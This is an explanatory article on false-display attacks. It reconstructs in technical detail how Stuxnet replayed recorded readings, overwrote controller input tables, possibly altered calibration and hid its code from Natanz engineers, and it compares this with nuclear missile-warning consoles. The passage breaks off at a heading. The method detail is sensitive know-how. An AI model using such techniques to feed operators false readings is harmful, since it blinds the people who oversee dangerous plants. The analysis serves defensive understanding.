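# False-Display Attacks: What Stuxnet Implies for Nuclear Warning Consoles and AI Summaries

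## What does a control-room screen show, and how can it be false?

A false display is a screen or report that shows operators something other than the real state of what they are watching. Faults routinely cause false displays, such as when a sensor drifts, a program hangs or a technician types in the wrong setting. When an intruder causes one on purpose, it is a false-display attack. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malware built to damage the machines at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, between about 2007 and 2010. It kept sending operators normal-looking readings while it interfered with the equipment.

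Operators in most control rooms act on a picture that computers assemble from measurements, because they cannot see what they are responsible for. Natanz is a good example of how this picture is made, because analysts have worked out the plant's instrumentation in unusual detail.

### The machines at Natanz

Natural uranium is less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and bombs need. Enrichment raises that share, and Natanz does it with gas centrifuges. In each one, a tall, narrow cylinder called the rotor holds uranium hexafluoride gas and spins inside a casing. The spin pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas nearer the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Pipes draw off the richer gas as "product" and the poorer gas as "tails".

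*To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the control-system security specialist Langner, reconstructs the layout of the Natanz plant from Stuxnet's code, press photographs and footage from Iranian television. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, normally turns at 63,000 revolutions a minute. One machine enriches uranium only a little, so engineers join many into a cascade, which is divided into stages. The machines within a stage share the same pipes, and each stage passes its enriched gas, the product, to the next stage in one direction and its depleted gas, the tails, to the next stage in the other. At the time of the attack, a Natanz cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Fresh gas entered at stage 10, the widest, with 24 machines, and the cascade narrowed to two machines at the product end and four at the tails end. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a study of the earliest known version by McDonald,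 O Murchu and colleagues at the security firm Symantec, reports the same list of stage sizes inside the malware, which is strong evidence that its makers were targeting Natanz.

The IR-1 derives from a European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole, and Iran never got it to run reliably. On Langner's account, the Iranians put up with constant breakage because they could build centrifuges faster than the machines crashed. That only works if one crash does not cause the next. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains that when a rotor crashes, most of its energy turns to heat, and a pulse of hot gas runs down the cascade and destroys more machines. Iran therefore needed a protection system that acts only when something goes wrong. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves. When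 the vibration passed a dangerous level, the valves shut within milliseconds and cut the machine off, so engineers could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running.

This fix created a new problem, because shutting off several centrifuges in one stage raises the gas pressure there. Centrifuges run close to a vacuum and tolerate very little extra pressure. A slight rise lowers the output, a larger one strains the rotors, and at about 100 millibar and room temperature the gas turns solid. So Iran also gave every stage an exhaust valve to release surplus gas into a dump system that other plants keep for emergencies. Langner compares the result to an intensive care unit. Urenco, the European company behind the original cascade, had run much the same design with no such valves and little instrumentation, but Natanz could not keep running without a steady supply of correct pressure readings.

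### One pressure reading, from the gas to the screen

For example, a gauge on a single stage's piping turns the pressure in that stage into an electrical signal. The gauge can drift or fail, so the reading can be wrong before it reaches a computer.

The signal goes to a pressure controller, a small unit that serves that one stage. The controller converts the signal to millibars, using calibration settings that correct for the gauge's known errors, and opens the exhaust valve when the pressure exceeds a set limit. Anyone who alters the calibration can make a high pressure read as normal, even though the gauge is working and the signal on the wire is true. Langner thinks, but is not certain, that Stuxnet did this. A false number at this point misleads people and also keeps the exhaust valve shut when it should open.

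From there a data link carries the number to the main controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves and motors. One Siemens controller handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The value can also change on the link. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. Its entry *Unauthorized Message* (2026) covers intruders who forge the messages that report a machine's condition.

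Inside the controller the reading becomes an entry in a table. MITRE's *I/O Image* (2020) sets out the cycle, which the controller repeats for as long as it runs:

1. It copies the state of all its inputs into a table in its memory.
2. It runs its program, which uses the table and does not go back to the physical inputs.
3. It writes the program's results to a second table, and from there to the valves and motors.

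Anyone who overwrites the first table changes the plant readings that the program uses. This need not require an unusual technique. MITRE's *Manipulate I/O Image* (2020) points out that controllers come with a function for overriding a physical input, which engineers use when they test programs.

The next link in the chain is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that shows operators the values held in controllers. In an example from the 2023 guide to industrial security by NIST, the American standards agency, the control centre collects data from its devices at fixed intervals, such as every five or sixty seconds. SCADA reads the value from the controller's memory and has no contact with the gauge. If the controller's program stops refreshing that memory, SCADA keeps collecting the last number stored there, and the screen shows a reading that was true an hour ago,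 without anyone having invented a false one.

Finally, the SCADA computer draws the display. The Natanz screen showed one cascade at a time, with a dot for each centrifuge (green for running, grey for cut off) and the pressure of each stage in millibars. A second set of figures appeared beside the pressures, which Langner takes to be the gap between the actual pressure and its set limit. An error or intrusion in this computer can falsify the display even when every value it receives is correct. MITRE's *Alarm Suppression* notes that intruders can also silence alarms while leaving the rest of the reporting intact.

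An operator who checks a stage's pressure is therefore reading a number from a computer's memory, produced by several conversions of a measurement of the gas. The valve symbols on the screen likewise show the valves' recorded positions.

How easily a false display can be detected depends on where along the chain the change happens. If someone alters only the drawing on one screen, a second screen or an engineer's laptop will show something different. If the false value enters at the controller's input table, then the control program, every SCADA screen, the stored records and the software alarms all receive it. Their agreement does not show that the value is correct, because they all depend on the same source. Spare equipment does not solve this problem. Langner thinks that Natanz most likely used a version of the Siemens controller with a twin that takes over if it breaks down, but a twin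 with the same program and the same inputs will produce the same wrong number. NIST similarly warns that redundancy in SCADA systems protects against faults but may not be enough against a malicious attack.

### Losing the picture and getting a false one

MITRE's ATT&CK distinguishes false information on an operator's screen from missing information. *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers an intruder changing the information that reaches operators, briefly or for a long time, while the process may be in a very different state from the one reported. *Loss of View* (2020) covers a lasting or permanent loss of reporting that requires someone to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand. A temporary loss that ends when the interference ends is called denial of view.

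Operators can usually tell when they have lost their view of the plant, because the screen goes blank, their password stops working, or error marks replace the values. They may then have no idea what the plant is doing, but most plants have a procedure for that. When ransomware struck the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro and its staff lost sight of some production systems, the company switched to manual operation, which was expensive but the right response.

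Manipulation of view gives operators no such cue. The screen looks as it does on an ordinary day, and on nearly all days that picture is correct. To catch a false normal reading by suspicion alone, an operator would have to distrust every normal reading. An operator can expose the falsehood by comparing the screen with something outside the chain, such as a gauge on the pipe, a noise, or a pile of broken parts. MITRE's advice for this technique therefore includes a separate channel for checking data from the main one. Software is not much help yet, and MITRE's *Detection of Manipulation of View* (2025) records no standard detection method. MITRE records none for loss of view either, so the two differ in what an operator will notice.

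False readings can also cause harm that a blank screen cannot. Operators tend to be careful when they have no readings, but if they believe false ones, they may send commands that would suit the displayed conditions but damage the real plant.

When a display freezes, operators lose their view of the process because no new data arrives, but the old values stay on screen and look current. This is in effect a false display, even if a crash caused it. Whether anyone notices depends partly on what is being measured. A pressure reading that never changes eventually looks odd, but a centrifuge's speed is supposed to be constant, so a frozen speed reading looks normal.

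### Hiding and inventing

An intruder may send operators inaccurate information to disguise changes or to provoke them into doing something harmful. NIST lists both among the things that can go wrong in an industrial system. MITRE makes much the same distinction for forged reports, which can show normal conditions or invented errors that draw attention away from the real trouble.

Stuxnet used a false display to hide something real. An intruder who does this wants the operators to do nothing, and the display has to stay convincing for as long as the interference continues, or at least until the damage no longer looks like sabotage. Throughout that time, physical evidence can undermine the deception, because centrifuges break and workers have to remove them.

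An intruder can also fake an emergency to make operators act, perhaps by shutting down a healthy machine or opening a breaker. The false display only has to last until someone decides to act. But an alarm makes people look harder, call colleagues and check other instruments, so a fake emergency gets more scrutiny than a display that falsely shows normal operation, if there is time to check. At a plant, the usual result of falling for a fake emergency is a needless shutdown.

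### The missile-warning chain

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of systems that warn a country's leaders of an attack and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) outlines the American version from open sources, as much of the system is secret. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars track the missile in flight. Software at processing centres searches the data for signs of a launch or a ballistic path. It raises an alert if the signal passes a preset threshold and at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat. Crews see the processed reports on warning consoles, command centres compare the alert with other sources, and the assessment goes to the President, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

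A nuclear warning system works much like the control system at Natanz. A sensor turns something physical into a signal, software turns the signal into a number and compares it with a limit, and a person in a distant room reads the result on a screen. A warning console shows processed reports of possible launches, just as a SCADA screen shows stored pressures. A false value could in principle enter at the sensor, on the link, in the processing or at the console. The two kinds of deception would be hiding a real launch and inventing an attack when nobody has launched anything. The invented alarm is at least as frightening as the hidden launch, because the response could be a nuclear strike.

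A warning crew cannot go and look at a missile on the far side of the world, whereas an engineer at Natanz who doubted the screen could walk into the hall and look at a gauge. The crew also has only minutes, while the plant's engineers had months. But the American rule of two sensors gives the crew a cross-check that the Natanz pressure reading never had. Heat seen from space and a radar echo depend on different physics, so one broken or corrupted sensor should not be able to produce both. That protection holds only while the two reports stay separate, and the purpose of a processing centre is to combine them.

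Could what happened to the plant operators also happen to the people who watch for nuclear attack? Saltini and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to enter NC3 mainly in warning and decision support. Would a false picture be harder to catch if the crew read a model's summary instead of the sensor reports?

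## How did Stuxnet make Natanz look normal?

Stuxnet contains two attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz, and they falsified the display in different ways. The earlier version, Stuxnet 0.5, closed valves so that the gas pressure rose, while the controllers and the operators received a recording of normal readings. The 2009 and 2010 versions changed the rotors' speed instead. Analysts agree that the speed readings would have looked normal during that attack, but they disagree about why.

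Langner's and Symantec's accounts both come from the malware's code. Comparing his early findings with Symantec's, Langner wrote that the code shows for certain what Stuxnet's makers intended but cannot establish what happened at Natanz. The timings that analysts give are therefore the ones written into the program, and may not match what happened at the plant. The two teams worked separately and, according to Langner, reached nearly the same results, so the points on which they agree are fairly solid.

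### Taking over the inputs

The early version of Stuxnet attacked the cascade protection system, which cut off failing centrifuges and released surplus gas. Langner found that as soon as Stuxnet infected a controller, it took over copying sensor readings into the input table and sending the program's commands to the valves. Until an attack began, it passed everything on unchanged, and the plant behaved as usual.

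Siemens left the table open to overwriting on purpose, for testing, as Langner (2017) points out in *Stuxnet und die Folgen*, the expanded German edition of his report. Stuxnet therefore needed no flaw in Siemens's software to do this. In effect, it moved the plant's program into a simulation while the real plant was running.

The malware also had to match each entry in the table to a gauge. McDonald and colleagues describe how it did this using the labels that the plant's engineers had given their valves and sensors. Each label named a section of the plant, a cascade and a device, and Stuxnet compared the labels with the layout it was written to look for. According to Symantec's shorter account, it looked for sections numbered A21 to A28 with at most 18 cascades each, which matches published descriptions of Natanz. It then picked the six cascades that fitted best, and it repeated the whole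 check whenever engineers loaded a new program into the controller.

A false display that depends on this much knowledge is fragile. Langner thinks that one programming mistake, or a change to the plant's layout, could have made the attack useless or crashed the controller, which the maintenance staff would have noticed at once. The code contains many error checks and stops the attack if any of them fails.

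### One run of the valve attack

McDonald and colleagues divide the attack into eight states, numbered 0 to 7, which ran in order and then started again.

In State 0, Stuxnet waited about 30 days for the plant to settle. The auxiliary valves, which control flow for a whole stage or cascade, had to hold their positions for 300 snapshots. Every cascade had to be either shut down or at least three days into operation. Either one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297. Most of the pressure readings linked to the auxiliary valves had to be within an expected range.

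The last condition was that between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had opened during the previous two days. By Langner's numbering, 15 of those 21 were the exhaust valves that released surplus pressure, and the other six were where gas entered and left the cascade. A few recent openings probably indicated that the cascades were working, since a plant with so many failing centrifuges had to vent gas now and then.

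These conditions suited the recording as well as the sabotage. A recording of a cascade starting up or recovering from a fault would have looked strange when played for two hours.

In state 1, the code copied the controller's inputs, both measurements and valve positions, 21 times at one-second intervals. This made a 21-second recording of a normal plant, including the small fluctuations that real gauges produce. Symantec had already found this step in an incomplete copy of the valve attack, which later versions of Stuxnet still carried, by the time it published version 1.4 of its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* in February 2011.

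The replay began in state 2. The plant's program now read the same 21 seconds over and over while Stuxnet shut off centrifuges. It closed the valves on every machine in the first two stages and the last two, which blocked the exits for both the enriched and the depleted gas. In most other stages it shut off between 50 and 83 percent of the machines, but it left stage 10, where fresh gas came in, open. In total it shut off 110 of the 164 machines. Within each stage it chose the starting point at random, so different machines could be affected each time. Gas kept entering at stage 10 but could no longer leave, so the pressure in the remaining machines climbed.

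The false picture also included data from after the quiet period. In state 3 the code opened valves at one end of a single cascade and took a fresh pressure reading there, which should have been low. It used that number in the later part of the replay. If the code had failed to capture a normal pressure in state 2, it skipped this step and used hard-coded default values, so the false reading would have been invented rather than measured.

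State 4 was another wait. It ended when the pressure near the feed stage rose to more than five times the expected value, when 46 minutes had passed since almost any auxiliary valve changed position, or after 2 hours and 3 minutes, whichever came first.

In state 5, Stuxnet opened all but three of the auxiliary valves and waited for at least 2 minutes and 53 seconds. In state 6, it continued the replay for another 6 minutes and 58 seconds and blocked any attempt to change the equipment's settings. In state 7, it cleared its data, which, according to the 2011 dossier, included the recording, and went back to waiting. A run that used the whole time limit would have lasted about 2 hours and 13 minutes. Langner notes that the routine repeated after several weeks.

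Neither analysis explains the purpose of the last ten minutes. They may have prepared for the end of the replay, when the screen switches from the recording to the real pressure. A real pressure of five times normal would have exposed the trick immediately, and opening the valves beforehand would probably have let much of the gas out. The two accounts are also hardest to reconcile on this part of the sequence. Langner writes that the exhaust valves stay shut during the attack, while McDonald and colleagues write that nearly all the auxiliary valves open towards the end. Both can be right if Langner is describing the period in which the pressure climbed.

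The analysts also interpret the attack's purpose differently. McDonald and colleagues point out that at five times normal pressure the gas could turn solid. Langner thinks the makers were careful to avoid this, since it would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and Iranian engineers could easily have found the cause afterwards. He thinks the code monitored the centrifuges, probably through their vibration sensors, and stopped in time. In his view, the aim was to weaken the rotors so that they broke early, but not necessarily during the attack, when the screens showed a healthy cascade.

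### Real pressure and displayed pressure

This example shows how far the real pressure could drift from the displayed pressure at one gauge near the feed stage, with normal pressure set at 100. The pressures are invented, as is the real pressure's steady rise of four points a minute. The 21-second recording, the threshold of five times normal and the length of the last two states come from Symantec's analysis.

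| Time since the replay began | Real pressure (illustrative) | Displayed pressure (illustrative) | What Stuxnet is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 seconds before, up to 0 | 99 to 101 | 99 to 101 | Recording |
| 0 | 100 | 99 to 101 | Starting the loop and closing valves |
| 25 minutes | 200 | 99 to 101 | Waiting |
| 50 minutes | 300 | 99 to 101 | Waiting |
| 75 minutes | 400 | 99 to 101 | Waiting |
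| 100 minutes | 500 | 99 to 101 | Opening the auxiliary valves |
| 103 minutes | 250 | 99 to 101 | Blocking all changes |
| 110 minutes | 105 | 105 | Ending the replay |

The operator's screen replays real readings from just before the attack, and the only odd thing about them is that they repeat exactly every 21 seconds. After 75 minutes, the displayed pressure is about a quarter of the real pressure. By the end of the attack, the loop has played about 314 times.

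Suppose the plant is set to release gas when the pressure passes 150. The real pressure gets there after twelve and a half minutes, but the plant releases no gas because the number its program compares with its limits stays between 99 and 101. If the operator becomes suspicious for some other reason and tries to change a valve, the command reaches the plant's program but not the valve.

### Who received false readings

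Stuxnet became famous for deceiving the plant's operators. They saw normal pressures, and because the recording included the valve positions, their screens presumably also showed the shut-off centrifuges as running. Langner thinks the press made too much of this. He considers it far more important that the controllers received false values, because they protected the plant automatically and in real time.

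The plant's own program therefore read the recording too. It kept running throughout the attack but found nothing to correct, and its software alarms stayed silent for the same reason. Langner describes the result as a combination of "denial-of-control" and "denial-of-view", in which neither the program nor the operators can detect the loss of control. What he calls denial-of-view is manipulation of view in ATT&CK's terms.

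A false table in the main controller had no effect on the pressure controllers, which read their own gauges and opened the exhaust valves independently. But the main controller could also operate those valves directly, which the plant needed for cleaning, and the attackers could have used this to hold them shut. Langner points out that each pressure controller had its own small display in the cascade hall. A maintenance worker standing in front of one during the attack would have seen the real pressure rising.

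This is his main reason for thinking that Stuxnet altered the calibration instead. The display in the hall would then have agreed with the screens in the control room. Stuxnet also had to alter the calibration of the gauges at the cascade's entrance and exits, because abnormal pressure readings there would have closed the feed and set off an alarm.

The calibration step is less certain than the rest. In 2013 Langner called it an assumption "with some uncertainty left", and in 2017 he wrote that the code suggests it. McDonald and colleagues do not describe it. If Langner is wrong, the displays in the hall could have contradicted those in the control room for up to two hours at a time.

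Finally, Stuxnet hid its changes from engineers who inspected the controller's program. To read that program, an engineer connects a Windows computer running Siemens's programming software, which fetches the code through a shared library file. Symantec found that Stuxnet replaced this file on the computers it infected. The replacement passed most requests through but interfered with 16 of the library's 109 functions. When an engineer listed the program's parts, it left out the parts Stuxnet had added. When an engineer requested a part Stuxnet had modified, it returned a copy with the changes removed. It also infected new code as the engineer loaded it.

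The dossier describes the later versions, but McDonald and colleagues report that the early version used the same technique with fewer functions. The method worked only if the engineer's computer was infected. An uninfected computer would have shown the added code to anyone who connected it and looked.

### The later version changed the rotor speed

The 2009 and 2010 versions still carried the valve attack but did not run it. In 2011 analysts disagreed about whether anyone had ever finished it. Symantec thought it was incomplete and disabled. Langner found this implausible and suggested that the missing piece might belong to the plant's own program, though he said he did not know whether the code had run at Natanz. Two years later Symantec mostly settled the question when it discovered Stuxnet 0.5, an earlier version that contained the complete attack, including the missing piece.

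The speed attack ran on a different, smaller controller that controls the 164 motors in each cascade. It sends instructions to frequency converters, which supply the motors with alternating current at a chosen frequency. One hertz corresponds to 60 revolutions a minute, so the IR-1's normal speed of 63,000 revolutions a minute corresponds to 1,050 hertz.

According to Symantec's dossier, the code monitored reports from the converters for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, then waited two more hours. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz, or 84,600 revolutions a minute, in a 15-minute phase, and let the plant return to normal. About 27 days later, in a 50-minute phase, it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz, or 120 revolutions a minute, and brought it back up to 1,064 hertz, close to the normal speed. After about another 27 days it repeated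 the high-speed phase, and it kept alternating between the two phases.

The high speed strains the rotor wall. The slow phase does damage as the rotor slows down and speeds back up, because it passes through critical speeds at which it vibrates and can break. Langner thinks the converters would have slowed the rotors smoothly, since a sudden stop would have been catastrophic and the equipment probably did not allow one.

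The false display in this attack covered much less of the plant. Stuxnet did not interfere with the protection system during the speed changes, so if a rotor broke, that system would have responded as usual and its screens would have correctly shown a grey dot for each lost machine. Operators could see that centrifuges were failing, but they could not tell why from the speed readings.

According to Symantec, the malware also suspended a part of the controller's program that runs ten times a second. Symantec assumed, but did not know, that the plant kept its emergency shutdown routine there. If it did, even operators who noticed a problem could not have shut the machines down safely.

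### Did the speed attack replay old readings?

Popular accounts often merge the two attacks and describe the 21-second recording as hiding the change in rotor speed. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet and says it appears in almost every publication on the subject. In his analysis, only the valve attack used the recording. Symantec's 2011 dossier does not attribute the recording to the speed attack either, but it does describe a different kind of playback.

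According to Symantec, Stuxnet recorded the converters' earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens's monitoring software, while the rotors were changing speed. The library that Stuxnet replaced on the Windows computer, which also hid the malware's code from engineers, would have supplied these old frequencies when WinCC requested data from the controller.

This claim rests on Symantec's study of the library functions that Stuxnet intercepted. The dossier makes it in one short paragraph, without the relevant code or a test with a running display. That paragraph comes directly after a list of intercepted functions, and the dossier says the purpose of some of them was still obscure. But the dossier documents in detail that Stuxnet stored the converters' frequencies on the controller and used them to time its attack. A record of normal speeds therefore existed, whether or not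 Stuxnet ever displayed it.

Langner bases his case on the code in the controller. In *How to Hijack a Controller*, an early article for control engineers, he reported that the speed attack read the converters' values and passed them on unchanged. It did not need to alter them because it suspended the plant's program during the attack, for up to 50 minutes, and a suspended program does not react to anything. In 2013 he added that, for technical reasons, the replay used in the valve attack would not have worked on the smaller controller.

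He also explained why the speeds would have looked normal even without a replay. The plant's program was suspended, so nothing updated the speeds in the controller's memory, and the monitoring software would have kept collecting the steady values from before the attack.

The dossier agrees with Langner on the central point that the original program stopped running during the speed changes. That leaves stale values in the controller's memory, so both teams' readings of the code support this explanation. Only Symantec's paragraph supports the playback through Windows.

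The two mechanisms could both have existed, however. Langner examined the controller and Symantec's claim concerns the Windows computer, so finding no replay on the controller does not prove that there was none on the computer. If both existed, the playback would mostly have replaced one normal-looking number with another. That makes it seem unnecessary, though Stuxnet's makers did unnecessary work elsewhere.

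Symantec's 2013 reports on the early version cover the valve attack but do not return to the playback claim. Langner's 2011 comparison of his results with Symantec's lists several disagreements, but not this one. The question is best treated as open, though the evidence leans towards Langner's explanation.

There may also have been no speed display to falsify. Langner could not find a WinCC screen in any of the photographs and films of the Natanz control rooms. But he infers from the attack code that the speed controllers were connected to WinCC, and in 2017 he suggested that the screens might have been elsewhere, such as in the cascade hall.

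The disagreement matters for how to check a suspicious reading. If the false speeds came only from the replaced library, an engineer could have exposed them by connecting an uninfected computer to the same controller. If the controller's memory was out of date, the uninfected computer would also have received the old speed, and only evidence from outside the controller, such as a direct reading from a converter or the sound of the rotors, could have contradicted it.

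## Did the false display fool the operators, and how was it exposed?

The engineers at Natanz seem to have replaced broken centrifuges for a long time without knowing why they were breaking. No public account describes anyone at the plant tracing the failures to the controllers before June 2010, when an antivirus company in Belarus found the malware on a PC. How much the false display added to the engineers' confusion is less clear, because Natanz's centrifuges broke so often that a moderate rise would have been hard to notice anyway.

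The evidence comes from people who each saw a different part of the operation. Malware analysts had only the code. Langner concedes that nobody knows how many controllers it infected, and that the trouble of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. Inspectors could count the machines but could not see why one had stopped. The officials who described the operation to David Sanger of the *New York Times* in 2012 claimed to know its purpose, but they spoke anonymously, and Langner thought they looked a little too eager to take credit.

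### What the inspectors counted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspects Natanz and reports each quarter on its centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used those reports to track module A26, a section of the plant with 2,952 centrifuges in 18 cascades.

| Date | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum, without gas | Disconnected |
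|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | at most 1 | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, but not all of them had necessarily broken. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that they had failed. That is over a tenth of the 8,692 centrifuges at the November peak. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to a tenth normally fail each year, so Iran lost about as many in a few months as it would normally lose in a year.

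A bad batch of centrifuges could also explain this. Albright and colleagues considered this possibility but found it odd that faulty machines would run so long before failing. They also could not confirm that the plant used the two makes of frequency converter that the speed attack looked for.

The case for Stuxnet rests on the timing and on numbers in the code. In 2008 a foreign official told the Institute for Science and International Security that the IR-1's nominal frequency was 1,064 hertz, a value that also appears in the code. The highest frequency in the code is close to the one at which the aluminium rotor would fly apart. These numbers are good evidence of the target but weak evidence of how many rotors broke.

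In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. That same month Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier but that his staff had stopped it from doing harm. Their statements conflict, and both men had reason to play down the damage.

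### Did enrichment slow down?

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, called the evidence for Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she relied on the IAEA's inventory data, in which the plant's performance improved every year, including the period of the supposed damage. She thought Stuxnet might have helped Iran on balance, by making the Iranians more careful about protecting their plants and letting them work quietly while the world believed they had suffered a major setback.

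Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. But output can grow while a plant runs badly. Albright and colleagues found that production rose in the months when centrifuges were breaking, and that afterwards Iran had to feed in more gas per kilogram produced. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (2011), Albright and Walrond reported that Iran was producing about 150 kilograms a month but needed 5,860 centrifuges, a disproportionate increase in machines over the year before.

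The Iran Times quoted the Institute's eventual view that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. The Institute added that 1,000 machines might matter more than they seemed, because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000.

The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without the malware. Barzashka grants that Natanz might have grown faster but sees no setback. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed the nuclear program by two years, but accepts that it did not significantly reduce production. Inspection data cannot settle this, because nobody knows how fast Natanz would have grown if it had not been infected.

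### Damage that looked like incompetence

Langner thinks people who call Stuxnet a failure have misunderstood its aim. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. He estimates that destroying every running machine at once would have delayed Iran by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

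Wearing the machines out slowly would cause a similar delay and also leave Iran's engineers with failures they could not explain. Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers wanted the plant's expensive control systems to seem "beyond their understanding". An engineer who thinks he has built the machine badly will inspect rotors and bearings and retrain the assembly staff, while the real cause remains.

Sanger's sources described much the same purpose, saying the failures were supposed to make the Iranians feel stupid. They also told him that Iran shut down whole cascades when only a few machines had failed, and that it dismissed staff. *Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2020), an article in an American intelligence journal, likewise describes "low morale" among the engineers. These accounts are not fully independent, because Langner cites Sanger's reporting. Sanger's officials were also describing the success of their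 own side's operation.

The two attacks probably differ in whether the false display or the slow damage hid the cause. The valve attack could not work without false readings, but afterwards the cause probably stayed hidden mainly because there were few failures. The Institute for Science and International Security pointed out that this attack could damage many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious. Normal pressure readings would have reassured nobody if hundreds of rotors had shattered in one afternoon.

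By early 2010 the losses were no longer small. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes inspectors noticing failures at an unprecedented rate. The cause apparently mystified the Iranian technicians as much as the inspectors. The false readings now mattered more, because normal-looking speeds suggested that the motors were not at fault. Albright and colleagues add that the malware switched off the converters' warnings about changes in speed. The IR-1's poor record then offered an innocent explanation for the failures.

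### The clues that remained

The most obvious clue was the noise, because a centrifuge's pitch rises and falls with its speed. In 2013 Langner thought that experienced staff would have noticed the slow phase if they had taken off their ear protection in the cascade hall. In a later video, transcribed in OTbase's *The Stuxnet Story*, he played recordings of the normal and raised speeds and said the operators would have had to be deaf to miss the change. He also said the cascades went silent in the slow phase, because people cannot hear a tone of 2 hertz.

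That is probably too strong. Albright and colleagues noted that the rotors might slow by less than 200 hertz in the 50 minutes. The pitch would then have dropped very gradually, by at most about four semitones, while other cascades ran nearby. The high-speed phase would have been easier to hear, but it was shorter and came only about every two months.

Stuxnet also left a trace on the network. Every five seconds, an infected computer running Siemens's monitoring software queried the controllers for data that the plant's own program did not contain. Langner's team saw this traffic in its laboratory and thought that anyone who properly analysed the connection would have realised within hours that something was wrong. But someone would have had to think to look, and Natanz may not have used that software for its speed controllers. An engineer could also have noticed the suspended program, but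 only if they had some reason to suspect the speeds.

According to Langner's account for OTbase, inspectors also noticed more uranium hexafluoride than usual in the dump system. He takes this as a possible sign of the valve attack, but it was weak evidence because ordinary centrifuge failures would also have sent gas there.

Langner says that engineers began searching for the cause of the breakages and that Iran shut down more than 600 centrifuges in August 2009, over 300 more in November and another 164 two months later. Sanger reported a rumour at the IAEA that the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. If so, they had found the right remedy, because a person in the hall is an independent channel, a source that shares no sensor, network or software with the screen. No public account describes what these observers noticed,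 or whether their reports led anyone to the controllers. A former member of Iran's national computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own in 2010 and was following his published findings.

### Exposure from a PC in Iran

The discovery came from outside the plant. On 17 June 2010, Sergey Ulasen, who was in Belarus and worked for a little-known antivirus company called VirusBlokAda, noticed an emailed report about a customer's PC in Iran that kept restarting (Zetter, 2011). He was looking at a Windows problem and had no reason to think about centrifuges. Langner did not conclude that the target was Iran's nuclear program until September.

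The makers' later choices had made Stuxnet's exposure much more likely. The early version spread only when someone carried it to an engineering computer or opened an infected project file there. It looked so much like ordinary Siemens project data that no antivirus company recognised it when someone submitted a sample to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in 2007. Identifying it took another six years and depended on what analysts had learned from the later versions.

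The 2009 and 2010 versions copied themselves from computer to computer, using several previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates. Langner suspects that the makers had lost their direct route into the plant and needed the malware to get there by spreading. Contractors then carried it on their laptops to other clients, and it reached roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. This spread made it more likely to cause problems in front of someone who knew malware, and the false readings at Natanz could not prevent that.

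In November 2010 Iran halted enrichment at Natanz. Langner says it did so to get rid of the malware. Albright and colleagues, writing a month later, could not tell whether the halt was for a clean-up or was caused by the damage.

### What the deception cost

Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. Crashing a cascade would have been much simpler, but to make the crashes look natural, the makers needed to know in detail how the plant's instruments worked and how much strain a rotor could take without breaking immediately.

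The attackers also needed people with access to the plant. Langner thinks they infected contractors who had good reason to visit Natanz and weaker security than the plant. Slashdot's *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the US-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* excerpts a 2019 Yahoo News story reporting that Dutch intelligence, at the request of the CIA and Israel, had recruited an insider who brought the malware in.

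Langner infers from the code's complexity that Stuxnet's makers tested it on a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges behave quite differently. Press reports support him. Peace News' *US/Israel responsible for major cyber attack* cites a January 2011 *New York Times* report of two years of testing at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. Lawfare cites Sanger's account that officials displayed pieces of a test-plant centrifuge in the White House Situation Room. Both reports rely on the newspaper's sources, and neither the US nor Israel has published a record of the tests.

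### Could others repeat it?

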